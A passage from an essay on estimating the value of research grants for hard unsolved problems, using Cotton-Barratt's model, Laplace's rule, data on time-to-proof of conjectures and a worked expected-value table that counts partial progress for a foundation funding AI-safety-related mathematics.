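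The problem may also be impossible to solve, and both the upper limit and the formula are based on the assumption that enough work will succeed. If the foundation thinks there is a 50% chance that no such proof can exist, it should halve the 0.29% to about 0.14%.

Choosing an even spread over orders of magnitude matters even more. If the foundation applied Laplace's rule and treated each researcher-year as a separate attempt, 100 failures would leave a chance of about 2% for the next two researcher-years and 50% for the next hundred. Those figures are five to seven times as high as Cotton-Barratt's. Laplace's rule assumes a 50% probability that a single researcher-year has a better than 50% chance of solving the problem, which is hard to believe of any problem worth a special grant. The even spread is more sensible here, though no data prove it right.

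Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, traced 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year fitted most of the record, and if that model is right, a century of failure is no reason to lower the estimate for next year. But several other curves fitted about as well, the number of mathematicians had grown, and the list probably left out many conjectures settled quickly.

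Hisano and Sornette were responding to an article that had used 18 mathematical problems to estimate a 50% chance that "P versus NP", a famous question about the limits of computers, would be answered by 2024. All 18 had been solved, so the sample left out the hardest problems. Their own estimate was 41%, and 2024 passed without an answer. Cotton-Barratt suggests using solved problems to estimate how quickly the chances fall in a variant of the model, which would introduce the same bias.

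The many AI results in mathematics that djbinder counted also make past effort harder to compare with new effort. If AI agents let the mathematician do 100 researcher-years' worth of work for the same $300,000, the model's estimate rises from 0.3% to 10%. But other groups can use the same agents, so somebody else may well solve the problem first.

Other people's work matters even without AI. Suppose the foundation needs the proof before companies build a certain kind of AI system, and others will spend another 100 researcher-years on the problem by then. The grant makes the difference only if the problem needs between 200 and 202 researcher-years in total. The chance of that is ln(202/200) / ln 1,000, or about 0.14%, half of the first estimate. The timing of AI also affects which work is worth funding. According to a project abstract from the Future of Life Institute, direct work on safety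 is better if human-level AI will arrive soon, and theoretical work is better if it is further away.

If there is no deadline, an extra grant mainly brings the solution forward. When a field does 10 researcher-years of work a year, two more years move the date by about two and a half months. Cotton-Barratt turns this into an estimate of the benefit from each extra dollar:

benefit per dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

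Here B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is current annual spending, and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. These guesses imply about $22 of benefit per dollar. The formula assumes that spending grows steadily and that other funders don't react to the extra money, so it is suitable only for a rough first comparison.

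### Counting partial progress

The model gives the mathematician's grant a 99.7% chance of not solving the problem and treats all of those outcomes as worthless, though in real research they rarely all are. Several scientists with the National Science Foundation's exploratory grants said they had shown that an idea could not work, which spares others the effort. Another did not pursue his early findings on computing with DNA, but they inspired others to build a new research community around the subject. Cotton-Barratt also treats a research field as many separate problems, and a grant that fails on the main one may still solve another.

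A grant model should therefore have an entry for partial progress alongside the one for a full solution. Suppose the foundation values a complete proof at $50 million. It also sees a 50% chance that the mathematician will develop a technique for testing today's AI models, which it values at $400,000:

| Outcome | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.29% | $50 million | $143,000 |
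| Useful technique | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | | $343,000 |

The total exceeds the $300,000 cost by $43,000. If the foundation had counted only one of the two outcomes, it would have declined.

The $400,000 should include only what the technique is worth if nobody ever finds the proof. The technique's contribution to a later proof belongs in the estimate for the full solution, and counting it in both places would overstate the grant's value. Partial progress can also be worth very little. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, so solving the other parts hardly helps. Coefficient Giving's grants for gene drives, a genetic technology that might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, have advanced the science but have not yet saved any lives.

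The foundation can check its estimate for partial progress against experience. If 15 of its first 30 grants of this kind produce a technique that someone uses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 31% to 69%, which is wide but excludes guesses of 20% and 80%. Thirty grants without a full solution, however, would be compatible with both the 0.29% rate and a rate ten times as high.
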